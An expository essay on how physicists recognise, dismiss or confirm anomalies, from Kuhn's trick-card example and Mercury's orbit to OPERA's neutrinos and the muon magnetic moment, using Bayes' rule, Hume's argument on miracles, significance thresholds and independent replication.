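An observer can apply Bayes' rule only to evidence they recognize. If they mistake a strange reading for an ordinary one, it won't count against accepted theory, no matter how much probability they have reserved for theories nobody has thought of. An *anomaly* is an observation that people would not expect, given accepted theory and their beliefs about the instruments. Physicists have overlooked some anomalies for decades, and have announced others that were caused by equipment faults, such as a badly connected cable.

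### Trick cards and missed discoveries

People can miss an anomaly that is directly in front of them. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. They showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

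On average the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick card. They recognized every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognize about 10% of the trick cards after a full second. All but one of the students reported at least one trick card as an ordinary card, such as a red six of spades as the six of hearts. Half of them saw a red spade or club as a compromise between red and black, such as a purple card or a black card in red light. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Six students noticed that the "spades" on a card seemed to be upside down. This was good evidence that they were hearts, which point down where spades point up, but two of the six never worked out what the card was.

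Experience with trick cards greatly reduced the time students needed to recognize one. Students whose first card was a trick card needed 360 milliseconds, those who had already recognized one trick card needed 230, and those who had seen two or three needed 84. Practice on normal cards did not help. These figures are too high to average 114 milliseconds, so the trend deserves more confidence than the exact values. The trend is also what we would expect from Bayes' rule, because a single red spade is strong evidence that the pack contains more of them.

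Some of the students' errors were reasonable, because in a 30-millisecond glimpse a person is more likely to misjudge a colour than to encounter a red spade. Bruner and Postman also argued in *On the Perception of Incongruity* that people actively resist seeing what they don't expect, which is less certain. FORRT's catalogue of replication studies lists only one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. Its results were mixed and did not fit the idea of resistance.

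The experiment became famous through Thomas Kuhn's book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn used it as a model of scientific discovery, though he allowed that it might be only a metaphor. At first scientists see only what they expect, then they sense that something is wrong, and eventually they adjust their categories until the anomaly becomes the expected result.

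One of his examples is nuclear fission. From 1934, physicists bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nuclei without realizing it. They expected to produce elements close to uranium in weight, so they mostly chose chemical tests for heavy elements. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann then found signs of barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. They wrote in 1939 that as chemists they ought to accept the result, but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet bring themselves to contradict all previous experience of nuclear physics. The delay lasted almost five years. A more generous prior alone would not have shortened it, because the choice of tests limited what physicists could find.

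The discovery of X-rays involved a similar oversight. On 8 November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing when it should have been dark, and he investigated for seven weeks before announcing a new kind of ray. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow without recognizing its significance. Lord Kelvin at first called the rays an elaborate hoax. Kuhn points out that no accepted law ruled them out. They undermined confidence in the equipment, because laboratories across Europe had been using cathode-ray tubes that must have been producing X-rays unnoticed.

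Physicists can also see an effect that isn't there because they expect to see it. In 1903, a few years after the discovery of X-rays, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching a faint spark get slightly brighter. Dozens of other scientists said they could see the effect. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that a measurement depended on, but the experimenters kept reporting the same readings.

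Kuhn argued that an anomaly stands out only against a precise expectation, so scientists can more easily detect the failures of a more precise theory. This counts against trying to make an AI open-minded by having it consider every instrument reading about equally likely. Such a system would never find any reading surprising, and it would miss anomalies that a firm believer in accepted theory would notice at once.

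### Facts that became anomalies later

Kuhn held that discovery begins when someone becomes aware of an anomaly. In *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, the physicist Alan Lightman and the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich describe five cases in which the order was reversed. In each case, most scientists treated a well-known fact as unremarkable until a new theory explained it, and people only then saw that the old theory had left it unexplained.

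Their oldest case is the apparent backward motion of Mars against the stars, which happens only when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, writing around AD 140, placed the Earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one. To match the observations, he had to assume that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each reached the point on its small circle nearest the Earth exactly when opposite the Sun, on every circuit. For about 1,400 years nobody remarked that this was odd. Copernicus's system needs no such assumption, because a planet appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and at that moment the Earth lies between the planet and the Sun. Gemma Frisius, the first person known to have called Ptolemy's assumption a problem, did so after Copernicus had offered the explanation.

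Newton's theory of gravity contained a similar coincidence. The mass that resists acceleration and the mass on which gravity pulls are separate ideas in the theory, but they are always equal, so a gold ball and a copper ball fall at the same rate. Newton tested this with pendulums containing nine materials, from gold to wheat. In the late nineteenth century, Loránd Eötvös confirmed it to within a few parts in a billion. Physicists accepted the equality as a fact until Einstein made it the foundation of general relativity.

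Such facts can go unnoticed because a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so a fact cannot count against the only theory anyone has. Suppose Newton's theory allowed the ratio of the two masses to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 with equal probability, and experiment showed that it was within five parts in a billion of 1. This result would not count against Newton's theory until somebody formulated a rival that required exact equality. It would then favour the rival by about 27 bits, enough to overcome a prior of less than one in a hundred million.

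Lightman and Gingerich blame the late recognition on three things: the difficulty of spotting such facts, a habit of ignoring problems that nobody knows how to solve, and the conservatism of science. They make this claim only about "certain" anomalies, and they mention one that physicists soon recognized as serious, Ernest Rutherford's discovery that atoms sometimes scatter particles straight backwards. Newton is also a partial exception, since the equality of inertial and gravitational mass puzzled him enough to test it. One of the five cases may not be an anomaly. It is the fine balance between gravity and expansion that the early universe needed for the two to be roughly comparable today. Few cosmologists worried about this balance until 1981, when Alan Guth proposed a mechanism to produce it, and some of those quoted by Lightman and Gingerich still considered it a philosophical question.

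### A missing planet and a new theory of gravity

Newton's law had seemed to fail before. For about sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's closest point to the Earth moves around its orbit. In another chapter of his book, *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn recounts that some people proposed changing the inverse square law, but few took them seriously. One of them was the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut, who suggested an extra term in 1747. By 1750 Clairaut had shown that the error was in the mathematics and that Newton's law gave the right answer.

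The next difficulty came from Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781. By 1821 astronomers could not fit its older and newer positions to a single orbit, and the planet kept drifting from its predicted positions. Some wondered whether gravity worked differently so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed that Newton's law of gravity was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at Le Verrier's position and found Neptune within one degree of it.

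In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was shifting slightly faster than the pull of the other planets could explain. The modern value of the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, which would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen it cross the Sun, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Two experienced observers also reported seeing it during the eclipse of 1878. Others searched and found nothing, and by the early twentieth century eclipse photographs had ruled out any body large enough to explain the excess.

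A few astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity might fall off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would have explained the excess precession of Mercury's orbit, but it did not fit the motion of the Moon. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the excess from general relativity and got 43 arcseconds per century without adjusting any parameters.

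Le Verrier's guess that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit was reasonable. An unseen planet had just explained an almost identical anomaly, and astronomers could test the new guess by looking for the planet. The anomaly's persistence did not necessarily mean there was a deeper problem, since a discrepancy in the Moon's orbit had lasted about as long and came from a mistake in the mathematics. Astronomers kept using Newton's theory for 56 years despite knowing that it didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit, which Kuhn regards as normal. He argues that scientists reject an established theory only when they have another to put in its place.

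### Two laws tested by the same process

In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron. By 1914 James Chadwick had shown that the electrons come out with a continuous range of energies, although each nucleus of a given kind should release the same amount. One explanation was that every electron started with the full energy and lost some on the way out. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by measuring the total heat from a radioactive sample in a container thick enough to absorb any known radiation. If the explanation was right, they should have found about 1.05 million electronvolts per decay, the maximum electron energy. They found about 0.35 million, close to the average, which left two-thirds of the expected energy unaccounted for.

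Niels Bohr was willing to believe that the missing energy really had disappeared, and that energy was conserved in nuclei only on average, if at all. He had proposed something similar about the scattering of light in 1924, and experiments had refuted it within a year. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen, electrically neutral particle carried the energy away. This was Le Verrier's strategy again, except that Pauli doubted anyone would ever detect the particle.

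Two developments favoured Pauli's proposal well before anyone detected his particle, now called the neutrino. In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory that used the particle to predict the distribution of electron energies. Measurements also showed that those energies had a sharp upper limit, exactly where energy conservation would put it if the neutrino sometimes carried away almost no energy. If energy were conserved only on average, there would be no reason for such a limit. Bohr conceded in 1936. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor in 1956.

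That same year, physicists began using beta decay to test another trusted principle, that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. This symmetry is called *parity*. Two particles that seemed otherwise identical had been found to decay into combinations with opposite mirror properties. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the evidence and found that parity had passed many tests for other forces, but nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes beta decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero so they could line up its nuclei with a magnetic field. By January 1957 they had shown that the electrons came out mainly opposite to the direction of the nuclear spin. A mirror parallel to the spin axis would reverse the spin but not the electrons' main direction, so the mirror image would show electrons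 coming out mainly along the spin, which does not happen.

Pauli, who had been right about energy conservation, wrongly expected parity to be conserved too. That January he wrote to a colleague that he would bet a large sum on the experiment giving a symmetrical result.

Evidence against parity had been available since 1928. Richard Cox and two colleagues in New York bounced electrons from radium off one metal target and then another, and counted consistently more on one side than on the other. The imbalance implied that the electrons were already spinning with a preferred handedness when they left the nucleus, which parity does not allow. Nobody drew this conclusion, although Cox's group reported the asymmetry without explaining it and his student Carl Chase found it again. Later experimenters switched to electrons from hot filaments, which are easier to work with but have no preferred handedness,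 so the effect disappeared. People then blamed the apparatus for the earlier results. In 1959, two years after Wu's result, Lee Grodzins pointed out what Cox had probably seen.

Changing the electron source made a real effect look like an instrumental one, which is the opposite of what usually happens when physicists try to repeat an anomaly. The effect was also recognized late, in the way Lightman and Gingerich describe. In 1928 no theory linked an electron's handedness to where it came from, so a sensible experimenter had no reason to think the source mattered.

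### A forbidden crystal and neutrinos that arrived early

On 8 April 1982, at the US National Bureau of Standards, the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman passed electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese and saw a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Sharp spots mean that the atoms are highly ordered, and crystallographers assumed that ordered atoms must form a unit that repeats at regular intervals. A theorem shows that such a structure can look the same after a half, third, quarter or sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth or a tenth. The head of Shechtman's research group handed him a textbook and later asked him to leave the group.

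The accepted explanation for patterns like this was *twinning*, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and imitate a forbidden symmetry. One journal rejected Shechtman's first paper, but another published a second paper, written with three co-authors, in November 1984. Within weeks, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of *quasicrystals*, structures that are perfectly ordered but never repeat. Mathematicians had known since the 1970s that tiles could cover a plane in this way. Most crystallographers changed their minds around 1987, after other groups had grown quasicrystals large enough for X-ray measurements, the method the field trusted most. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, defended twinning until his death in 1994. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

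The theorem that seemed to rule out Shechtman's crystal is correct, but it applies only to repeating structures. Crystallographers had mistakenly assumed, without questioning it, that every ordered solid repeats. Like anything a no-go theorem rules out, the crystal was impossible only if the theorem's assumption held.

In September 2011, two weeks before that prize, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos had gone about 730 kilometres through the Earth, from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and arrived some 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had looked for a mistake for months. They put the discrepancy at six standard deviations, or *sigma*, more than the five that particle physicists usually require for a discovery. They asked other physicists to help find the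 error.

Strong evidence against the result already existed. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same fraction as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But those neutrinos had much lower energies, so a determined defender of the result could suppose that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

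In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same answer. This ruled out an error in the statistical treatment of long pulses, but the new measurement used the same timing system. In February 2012 the collaboration disclosed that a badly connected optical fibre had delayed the signal from a GPS receiver, and that a clock had been running slightly fast. The fibre fault alone would have made the neutrinos seem to arrive even earlier than measured, but the clock error partly cancelled it. In March a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, reported that neutrinos from the same beam arrived when light would have. By June OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso had reached the same result.

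Disbelief was a reasonable first response to both Shechtman's and OPERA's results, but the two fared differently when other people tested them with different equipment. Other laboratories made the alloy and kept finding the forbidden symmetry, while the neutrinos' early arrival disappeared when physicists timed them another way. OPERA's own repetition of the measurement could not have revealed the error, because a loose fibre delays every signal that passes through it.

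### Three recent anomalies

Physicists have found two prominent anomalies this century in tests of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and all the forces except gravity. One concerns the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength depends slightly on every kind of particle that can briefly appear around the muon, including undiscovered ones, so a precise measurement tests whether the list of known particles is complete.

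In 2001, an experiment at Brookhaven found that the muon's magnetic moment was higher than predicted, and the gap later grew to about 3.5 sigma. Physicists then moved the experiment's storage ring to Fermilab, near Chicago, where a new team confirmed the Brookhaven value. *Status and prospects of Muon g-2 experiment* (2025) reports that the gap between measurement and prediction reached 5.2 sigma at its height. The gap has now almost vanished. The final value in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) is fully compatible with a 2025 prediction. The figures below are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

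| | Predicted | Measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 prediction, first three Fermilab runs | 116,591,811 ± 43 | 116,592,059 ± 22 | 5.2 sigma |
| 2025 prediction, final world average | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 0.6 sigma |

The measurement rose by about 12 units and the prediction by 222, more than five times the uncertainty theorists had given for the prediction in 2020. Almost all of the change in the prediction came from the estimated effect of short-lived particles that feel the strong nuclear force. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) puts the increase in that estimate at about 200 units. In 2020 theorists inferred the effect from data on collisions between electrons and positrons. The 2025 prediction instead uses *lattice* calculations, which simulate the strong force on a grid of points.

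*The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) reports that a newer collision experiment in Novosibirsk, CMD-3, now disagrees with the earlier ones so strongly that physicists cannot sensibly average the results. Aguillard and colleagues want the disagreement between the lattice calculations and the collision data resolved before anyone treats the comparison with theory as firm. New particles are now an unlikely explanation for the 5.2 sigma discrepancy. Either the older collision data or the way theorists used them probably contained an error that the stated uncertainty did not cover.

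The other anomaly concerns the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab published a mass of 80.4335 GeV, about seven sigma above the Standard Model's prediction of roughly 80.357 GeV. *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions* (Dumé, 2026) describes a later measurement of similar precision at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The CMS collaboration analyzed more than a billion proton collisions there and found a mass of 80.3602 GeV.

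The review by the Particle Data Group (2026), which compiles the reference values of particle physics, gives all the measurements only a 0.06% probability of being compatible. Leaving out CDF's raises that to 96.9%. Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, use an average of 80.3625 GeV that excludes CDF because its result lies almost four sigma from the rest, even after an adjustment that puts all the measurements on the same footing and widens CDF's uncertainty. This is a weaker reason to reject a result than finding a loose fibre, because disagreement with other measurements does not explain what went wrong. Still, the other measurements come from five sets of data at three colliders, including the one CDF used, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all shared the same mistake.

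An anomaly involving dark energy, the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up, is harder to judge. The standard cosmological model assumes that dark energy's density never changes. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, combined its data with other observations and found that they favored dark energy that has been weakening, by 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team included. Later that year, recalibrating the catalogue that gave the highest figure reduced that figure to 3.2 sigma. The 2025 evidence doesn't settle the question. The prior against changing dark energy should be much milder than the prior against faster-than-light neutrinos, because a constant density is the simplest assumption and no well-tested law requires it.

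### How often did the accepted law survive?

| Case | Expectation at stake | From anomaly to settlement | What decided it | Did the expectation survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's orbit | Inverse square law | About 60 years, to 1750 | Corrected mathematics | Yes |
| Uranus | Newtonian gravity | 1821–1846 | Sighting of Neptune | Yes |
| Mercury | Newtonian gravity | 1859–1915 | General relativity | No |
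| Missing energy in beta decay | Energy conservation | 1927–1956 | Fermi's theory, then detection of the neutrino | Yes |
| Asymmetry in beta decay | Mirror symmetry | 1928–1957 | Experiments designed to test it | No |
| Products of uranium | Nuclei lose only small pieces | 1934–1939 | Chemical identification of barium | No |
| Tenfold crystal | Ordered solids repeat | 1982 to about 1987 | X-ray measurements on larger samples | No |
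| Early neutrinos | Speed-of-light limit | September 2011 to June 2012 | Faulty fibre and independent timing | Yes |
| Muon's magnetism | Standard Model | 2001–2025 | New calculation | Probably |
| W boson's mass | Standard Model | 2022–2026 | Other measurements | Probably |
| Changing dark energy | Constant density | Since 2024 | Nothing yet | Unknown |

The expectation held, or probably held, in six of the ten resolved cases. Even in those six, physicists were wrong about something, whether it was the list of planets, the list of particles, a calculation or the state of a cable. Physicists preserved energy conservation in beta decay only by accepting a new particle, so defending an old law could still require new physics.

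The table's six out of ten is surely much too low an estimate of how often accepted physics survives an anomaly, because famous cases are a biased sample. Textbooks include the anomalies that led to discoveries and a few spectacular mistakes, but leave out the thousands of odd readings that someone quickly traced to a fault such as a bad connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 anomalies reveal new physics, and that eight of those 10 become famous, along with eight of the other 990. Half of the famous anomalies would then be real, although only 1% of all anomalies were. Kuhn observes that there are always some discrepancies between theory and nature, and that scientists sooner or later resolve most of them within the existing theory.

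Missed anomalies distort the record in the opposite direction. Cox's experiment is in the history books only because Wu and her colleagues later proved that parity fails. Otherwise, physicists would still blame the asymmetry he found on a fault in an old apparatus, and we cannot know how many other results dismissed this way deserve another look. The record therefore makes announced anomalies look more trustworthy than they are, and scientists look better at noticing real ones than they are. An AI that learned about anomalies mainly from textbooks could pick up both errors.

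The loss from missing an anomaly is hard to measure because it depends on what people could have done with the finding. Physicists in 1928 had no theory of the weak force, so recognizing Cox's asymmetry might not have taken them far. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds could hardly have led anyone to general relativity before Einstein had special relativity to build on. Fission is different because chemists had the means to identify barium in 1934, and the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces. Almost nobody followed up her suggestion, though it is unclear whether the world would have been better off if fission had been discovered then.

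False anomalies have mostly wasted time and damaged reputations. OPERA's took nine months to clear up and prompted many theoretical papers about an effect that did not exist, and two of the experiment's leaders eventually resigned. The muon anomaly led theorists to spend two decades on particles that probably don't exist, but it also motivated a measurement more than four times as precise as Brookhaven's and improvements in lattice calculations. The harm was limited partly because nobody had to do anything drastic in response to the results. OPERA's physicists published their measurement and asked for help checking it, and relativity remained in use everywhere else in the meantime.

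## When a result contradicts a trusted law, which should give way?

When OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, most physicists trusted relativity and suspected the measurement. David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) gives a general argument for this response. Hume argues that people trust both laws of nature and witnesses because of past experience, but witnesses have sometimes been wrong, while a law of nature has never failed. Testimony can therefore establish an exception to a law only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the exception. When someone tells Hume that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that this happened or that the person is lying or mistaken, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

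Hume's argument about religious miracles applies equally to a physicist who reads about a surprising experiment. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1917) objected in *Hume's Theory of the Credibility of Miracles* that the argument would stop people from ever revising a law. Scientists have given up many supposed laws after somebody reported an exception. To everyone who had not seen the exception, the first report had the same standing as a miracle story, so on Hume's argument they should have rejected it and kept believing the law as firmly as before. They would have been just as sure of the law when they heard a second report, or a hundredth, and would have rejected those too. They would also have had no reason to investigate, because people investigate a law only once they have begun to doubt it.

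Broad considered a milder reading of Hume's argument, on which each report weakens belief in the law a little but can never turn it into doubt. He found nothing in the argument to explain why belief should stop weakening before that point. He thought that no evidence had yet proved a miracle, but that Hume had no right to say in advance that none could.

Bayes' rule keeps what is sound in Hume's argument and avoids Broad's difficulty. As long as the prior is above zero, a report raises the odds of an event if the report is more probable when the event happened than when it did not, and each later report updates those new odds. The rule also corrects a mistake in Hume's comparison. The philosopher Peter Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*, shows that one should compare the probability of the event with the probability of a false report *of that same event*, not with the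 witness's general rate of error.

His example is a newspaper that prints a lottery's winning number correctly 99% of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets and the paper prints your number. The chance of a misprint is 1% and your chance of winning was 0.1%, so by Hume's rule you should never believe the paper. But a misprint could show any of 999 wrong numbers. The chance that your ticket lost and the paper printed its number anyway is therefore about 1 in 100,000, while the chance that it won and the paper printed its number is about 99 in 100,000, so you can be 99% confident that you won.

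A faulty cable can shift a reading by almost any amount, so an anomalous reading is harder to blame on the cable if it matches a value that a new theory predicted precisely. The OPERA experiment's 2011 result lacked this support, because nobody had predicted that neutrinos would arrive 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

### A telepathy experiment

The physicist Edwin Jaynes worked through an extreme case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). His data came from Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman's 1954 book on telepathy. Gloria Stewart had tried to identify cards she could not see, with a one in five chance of guessing each correctly. Over 37,100 trials, guessing would produce about 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77. The book reported 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that.

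We can compare luck with the hypothesis that telepathy let her name 25.36% of the cards, the proportion she got right. Each trial provides only about a hundredth of a bit of evidence on average, but together the trials favour telepathy over luck by about 10¹³⁶ to 1. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at one in ten billion. If luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, he would have had to be nearly certain of telepathy despite that prior.

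Jaynes did not conclude that Mrs Stewart was telepathic, because other things could have produced the same figures. Someone might have made errors in the records, Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the results. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive, and he judged each of them more probable than telepathy.

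Suppose deception in all its forms had a prior of one in 1,000 and would produce the reported score as easily as telepathy would. The data then raise the probability of deception from 0.1% to more than 99.9999%. They also raise the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to one in ten million, but further trials with the same success rate could not raise it more. Another 37,100 such trials would only make luck even less credible.

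This limit is quite general. Write N for a new law, F for a fault or fraud, and D for the data. Even if the new law is false, the fault could still produce the data, so P(D | not-N) is at least P(F) × P(D | F). It follows that

P(D | N) / P(D | not-N) ≤ [1 / P(F)] × [P(D | N) / P(D | F)]

If the fault predicts the data as well as the new law does, the last factor is 1, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the new law cannot exceed 1/P(F). The most probable mundane way of producing the same data therefore limits the evidence for the law. With a fault probability of one in 1,000, a single experiment can supply at most 10 bits of evidence, however statistically significant its result.

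Jaynes concluded that a person can tell the truth and still be disbelieved by people who are reasoning correctly. This happened to him after he and a student, Larry Bretthorst, developed a method that estimated the frequencies in a signal orders of magnitude more precisely than the usual one. He thought people would have believed a claim of 50% improvement at once, but the real claim was so large that readers found it more likely that the two were charlatans. They won acceptance by giving away their programs, so that anyone could try the method on data of their own choosing.

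Educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, which was reasonable but wrong. In 1803 a shower of stones fell at L'Aigle in France, and scientists could examine the fragments. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who later wrote about how much testimony it would take to accept a suspension of natural law, was among those who changed their minds.

An estimate of P(F), the probability of a fault, should allow for faults that nobody has thought of. Broad mentions the rumour, widely believed in England in 1914, that 80,000 Russian soldiers had passed through the country. As he understood it, the rumour started when somebody read a telegram telling an egg merchant that 80,000 Russians were coming, meaning eggs. No historian would guess this explanation, and one who did would probably find it less plausible than the rumour itself. A team that searches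 for months and finds nothing wrong has good reason to lower its estimate of P(F), but it should still leave some probability for causes this odd.

### What a higher threshold can and cannot do

Suppose a new law has a prior probability of 10⁻¹², an undetected fault has a prior probability of 10⁻³, and both predict a reading equally well. The odds of the new law against the fault start at 10⁻⁹, or one to a billion. If errors are normally distributed, a reading z sigma from accepted theory's prediction is e^(z²/2) times as probable under a hypothesis that predicts it exactly as under accepted theory with working equipment.

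| Distance from accepted theory | Likelihood ratio against chance | Probability of chance | Probability of a fault | Probability of the new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 90 | 92% | 8% | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 sigma | 270,000 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 sigma | 8 × 10¹³ | 10⁻¹¹ | nearly 100% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 sigma | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 10⁻⁸⁴ | nearly 100% | 10⁻⁹ |

Going from five sigma to twenty makes practically no difference to the case for the new law. Above about 3.7 sigma, a fault replaces chance as the best explanation, and extra significance only confirms that the result isn't due to chance. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) places a similar change in real searches well before five sigma, and probably closer to three. At that point, physicists stop worrying about chance and start asking whether they are seeing new physics or an uncontrolled *systematic* error, which shifts readings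 in a way that averaging does not remove.

Particle physicists nevertheless require five sigma for a discovery, which means that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than once in about three million tries. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, the physicist Louis Lyons (2013) argues against using this threshold for every claim. One reason he gives is that physicists demand more evidence for claims they find less credible, even when their formal statistical methods don't use priors. He calls this the subconscious Bayes factor. For example, he would need extremely strong data before accepting that proton collisions fail to conserve energy. He suggests graded thresholds, some of which are given below.

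| Claim | Degree of surprise | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Production of single top quarks, which the Standard Model predicts | None | 3 sigma |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Surprising | 4 sigma |
| Higgs boson | Medium | 5 sigma |
| Supersymmetric particles | Surprising | 7 sigma |
| Gravitational waves | None | 7 sigma |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | More than 8 sigma |

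Surprise is only one of his criteria. Gravitational waves were expected to exist, but a signal could come at any time, at many frequencies and in many shapes, so random noise could resemble one in many ways. This is called the *look-elsewhere effect*. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a search at Fermilab that scanned 5,036 distributions of particle masses for unexpected bumps. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of showing a bump of a certain size, about five such bumps would appear even without new physics.

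The effect is harder to measure when a flexible machine-learning model searches the data for anything unusual, because nobody has listed the places it looks. Physicists can still run the whole procedure many times on simulated data without new physics and see how often it reports a result as striking as the real one. That may mean retraining the model for every simulation, which takes a lot of computing.

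Lyons offered his numbers to provoke discussion, and the principle behind them is right: a less credible claim needs stronger evidence. But a higher threshold protects mainly against chance, and only somewhat against underestimated errors. If systematic error dominates a measurement and is twice as large as estimated, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma result, which chance would produce about 20,000 times more often than a true five-sigma one. An eight-sigma result would still be four sigma. A higher threshold may not protect against a fault that nobody has included in the error estimate, because such a fault could be any size.

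The muon anomaly passed the four-sigma threshold that Lyons proposed for it, yet it almost vanished once theorists revised their prediction. Lyons would rather deal with doubtful systematic errors directly than raise everyone's threshold to allow for them. He passes on physicist Bob Cousins's suggestion to calculate how large the systematic error would have to be to reduce the result to five sigma, and then judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

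### Why independent replication works

Independent replications can help distinguish a new law from a fault in the original experiment, which greater statistical significance cannot do. Suppose a replication would always agree with the original result if the new law is true, but only one time in 1,000 if a fault caused that result. Each agreement then multiplies the odds of the new law against a fault by 1,000, which adds about 10 bits of evidence.

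| Replications that agree | Odds of the new law against a fault | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁹ | −30 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | −20 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | −10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | +10 |

For a hypothesis with a prior of 10⁻¹², the original experiment and three replications, each supplying 10 bits of evidence, bring the odds to even. A fourth replication raises the total to 50 bits and the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favor.

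Multiplying the probabilities of one in 1,000 is valid only if the laboratories' errors are independent, meaning that an error at one laboratory makes the same error no more likely at the next. Suppose instead that one fault in 100,000 affects all the laboratories, perhaps because they bought the same component or used the same flawed table of constants. The odds in favor of the new law then level off at about one to 10,000. A hundred more replications would not raise them, since they could all share the fault.

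Whether there are four replications or four hundred, the odds can reach 1,000 to 1 only if fewer than one fault in about a trillion is of the shared kind. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that figure for laboratories that use similar methods. This is also a reason not to set priors as low as 10⁻¹² for hypotheses an AI should be able to learn. The best way to make shared faults less likely is to vary everything that could cause one, including the equipment, the people, and the physical principle behind the measurement. A device that many people rely on every day, and that could not work unless the new law were true, would be even stronger evidence.

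In the 1830s Charles Babbage, the English designer of early computing machines, argued against Hume that enough independent witnesses can make any miracle credible, however improbable, provided that each tells the truth more often than not. They need not be very reliable. If each would affirm a miracle 90% of the time when it happened and 30% of the time when it did not, each one's testimony triples the odds that it happened, and 26 of them can overcome odds of a trillion to one against. This looks absurd because 26 real witnesses are rarely independent. They talk to each other, want the same thing to be true, or were fooled by the same trick.

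Hume came close to accepting the point. He imagined that writers in every language agreed that the whole Earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers found the same tradition everywhere. He said philosophers ought to believe it in that case and look for the cause. But if all the English historians, physicians and courtiers agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, lain buried for a month, and then returned to rule for three more years, he would conclude that she had only pretended to die. This may not be how Hume would have explained the difference, but the independence of the witnesses makes sense of it, because a royal court could organise a fraud that people all over the world who had never been in contact could not.

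### Thin tails and heavy tails

Many conflicts are over a number, so the reasoner can split the difference. Suppose accepted theory puts some quantity at 0, and an AI represents its confidence in the theory as a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An instrument then reads 10, and the AI assumes that the instrument's errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

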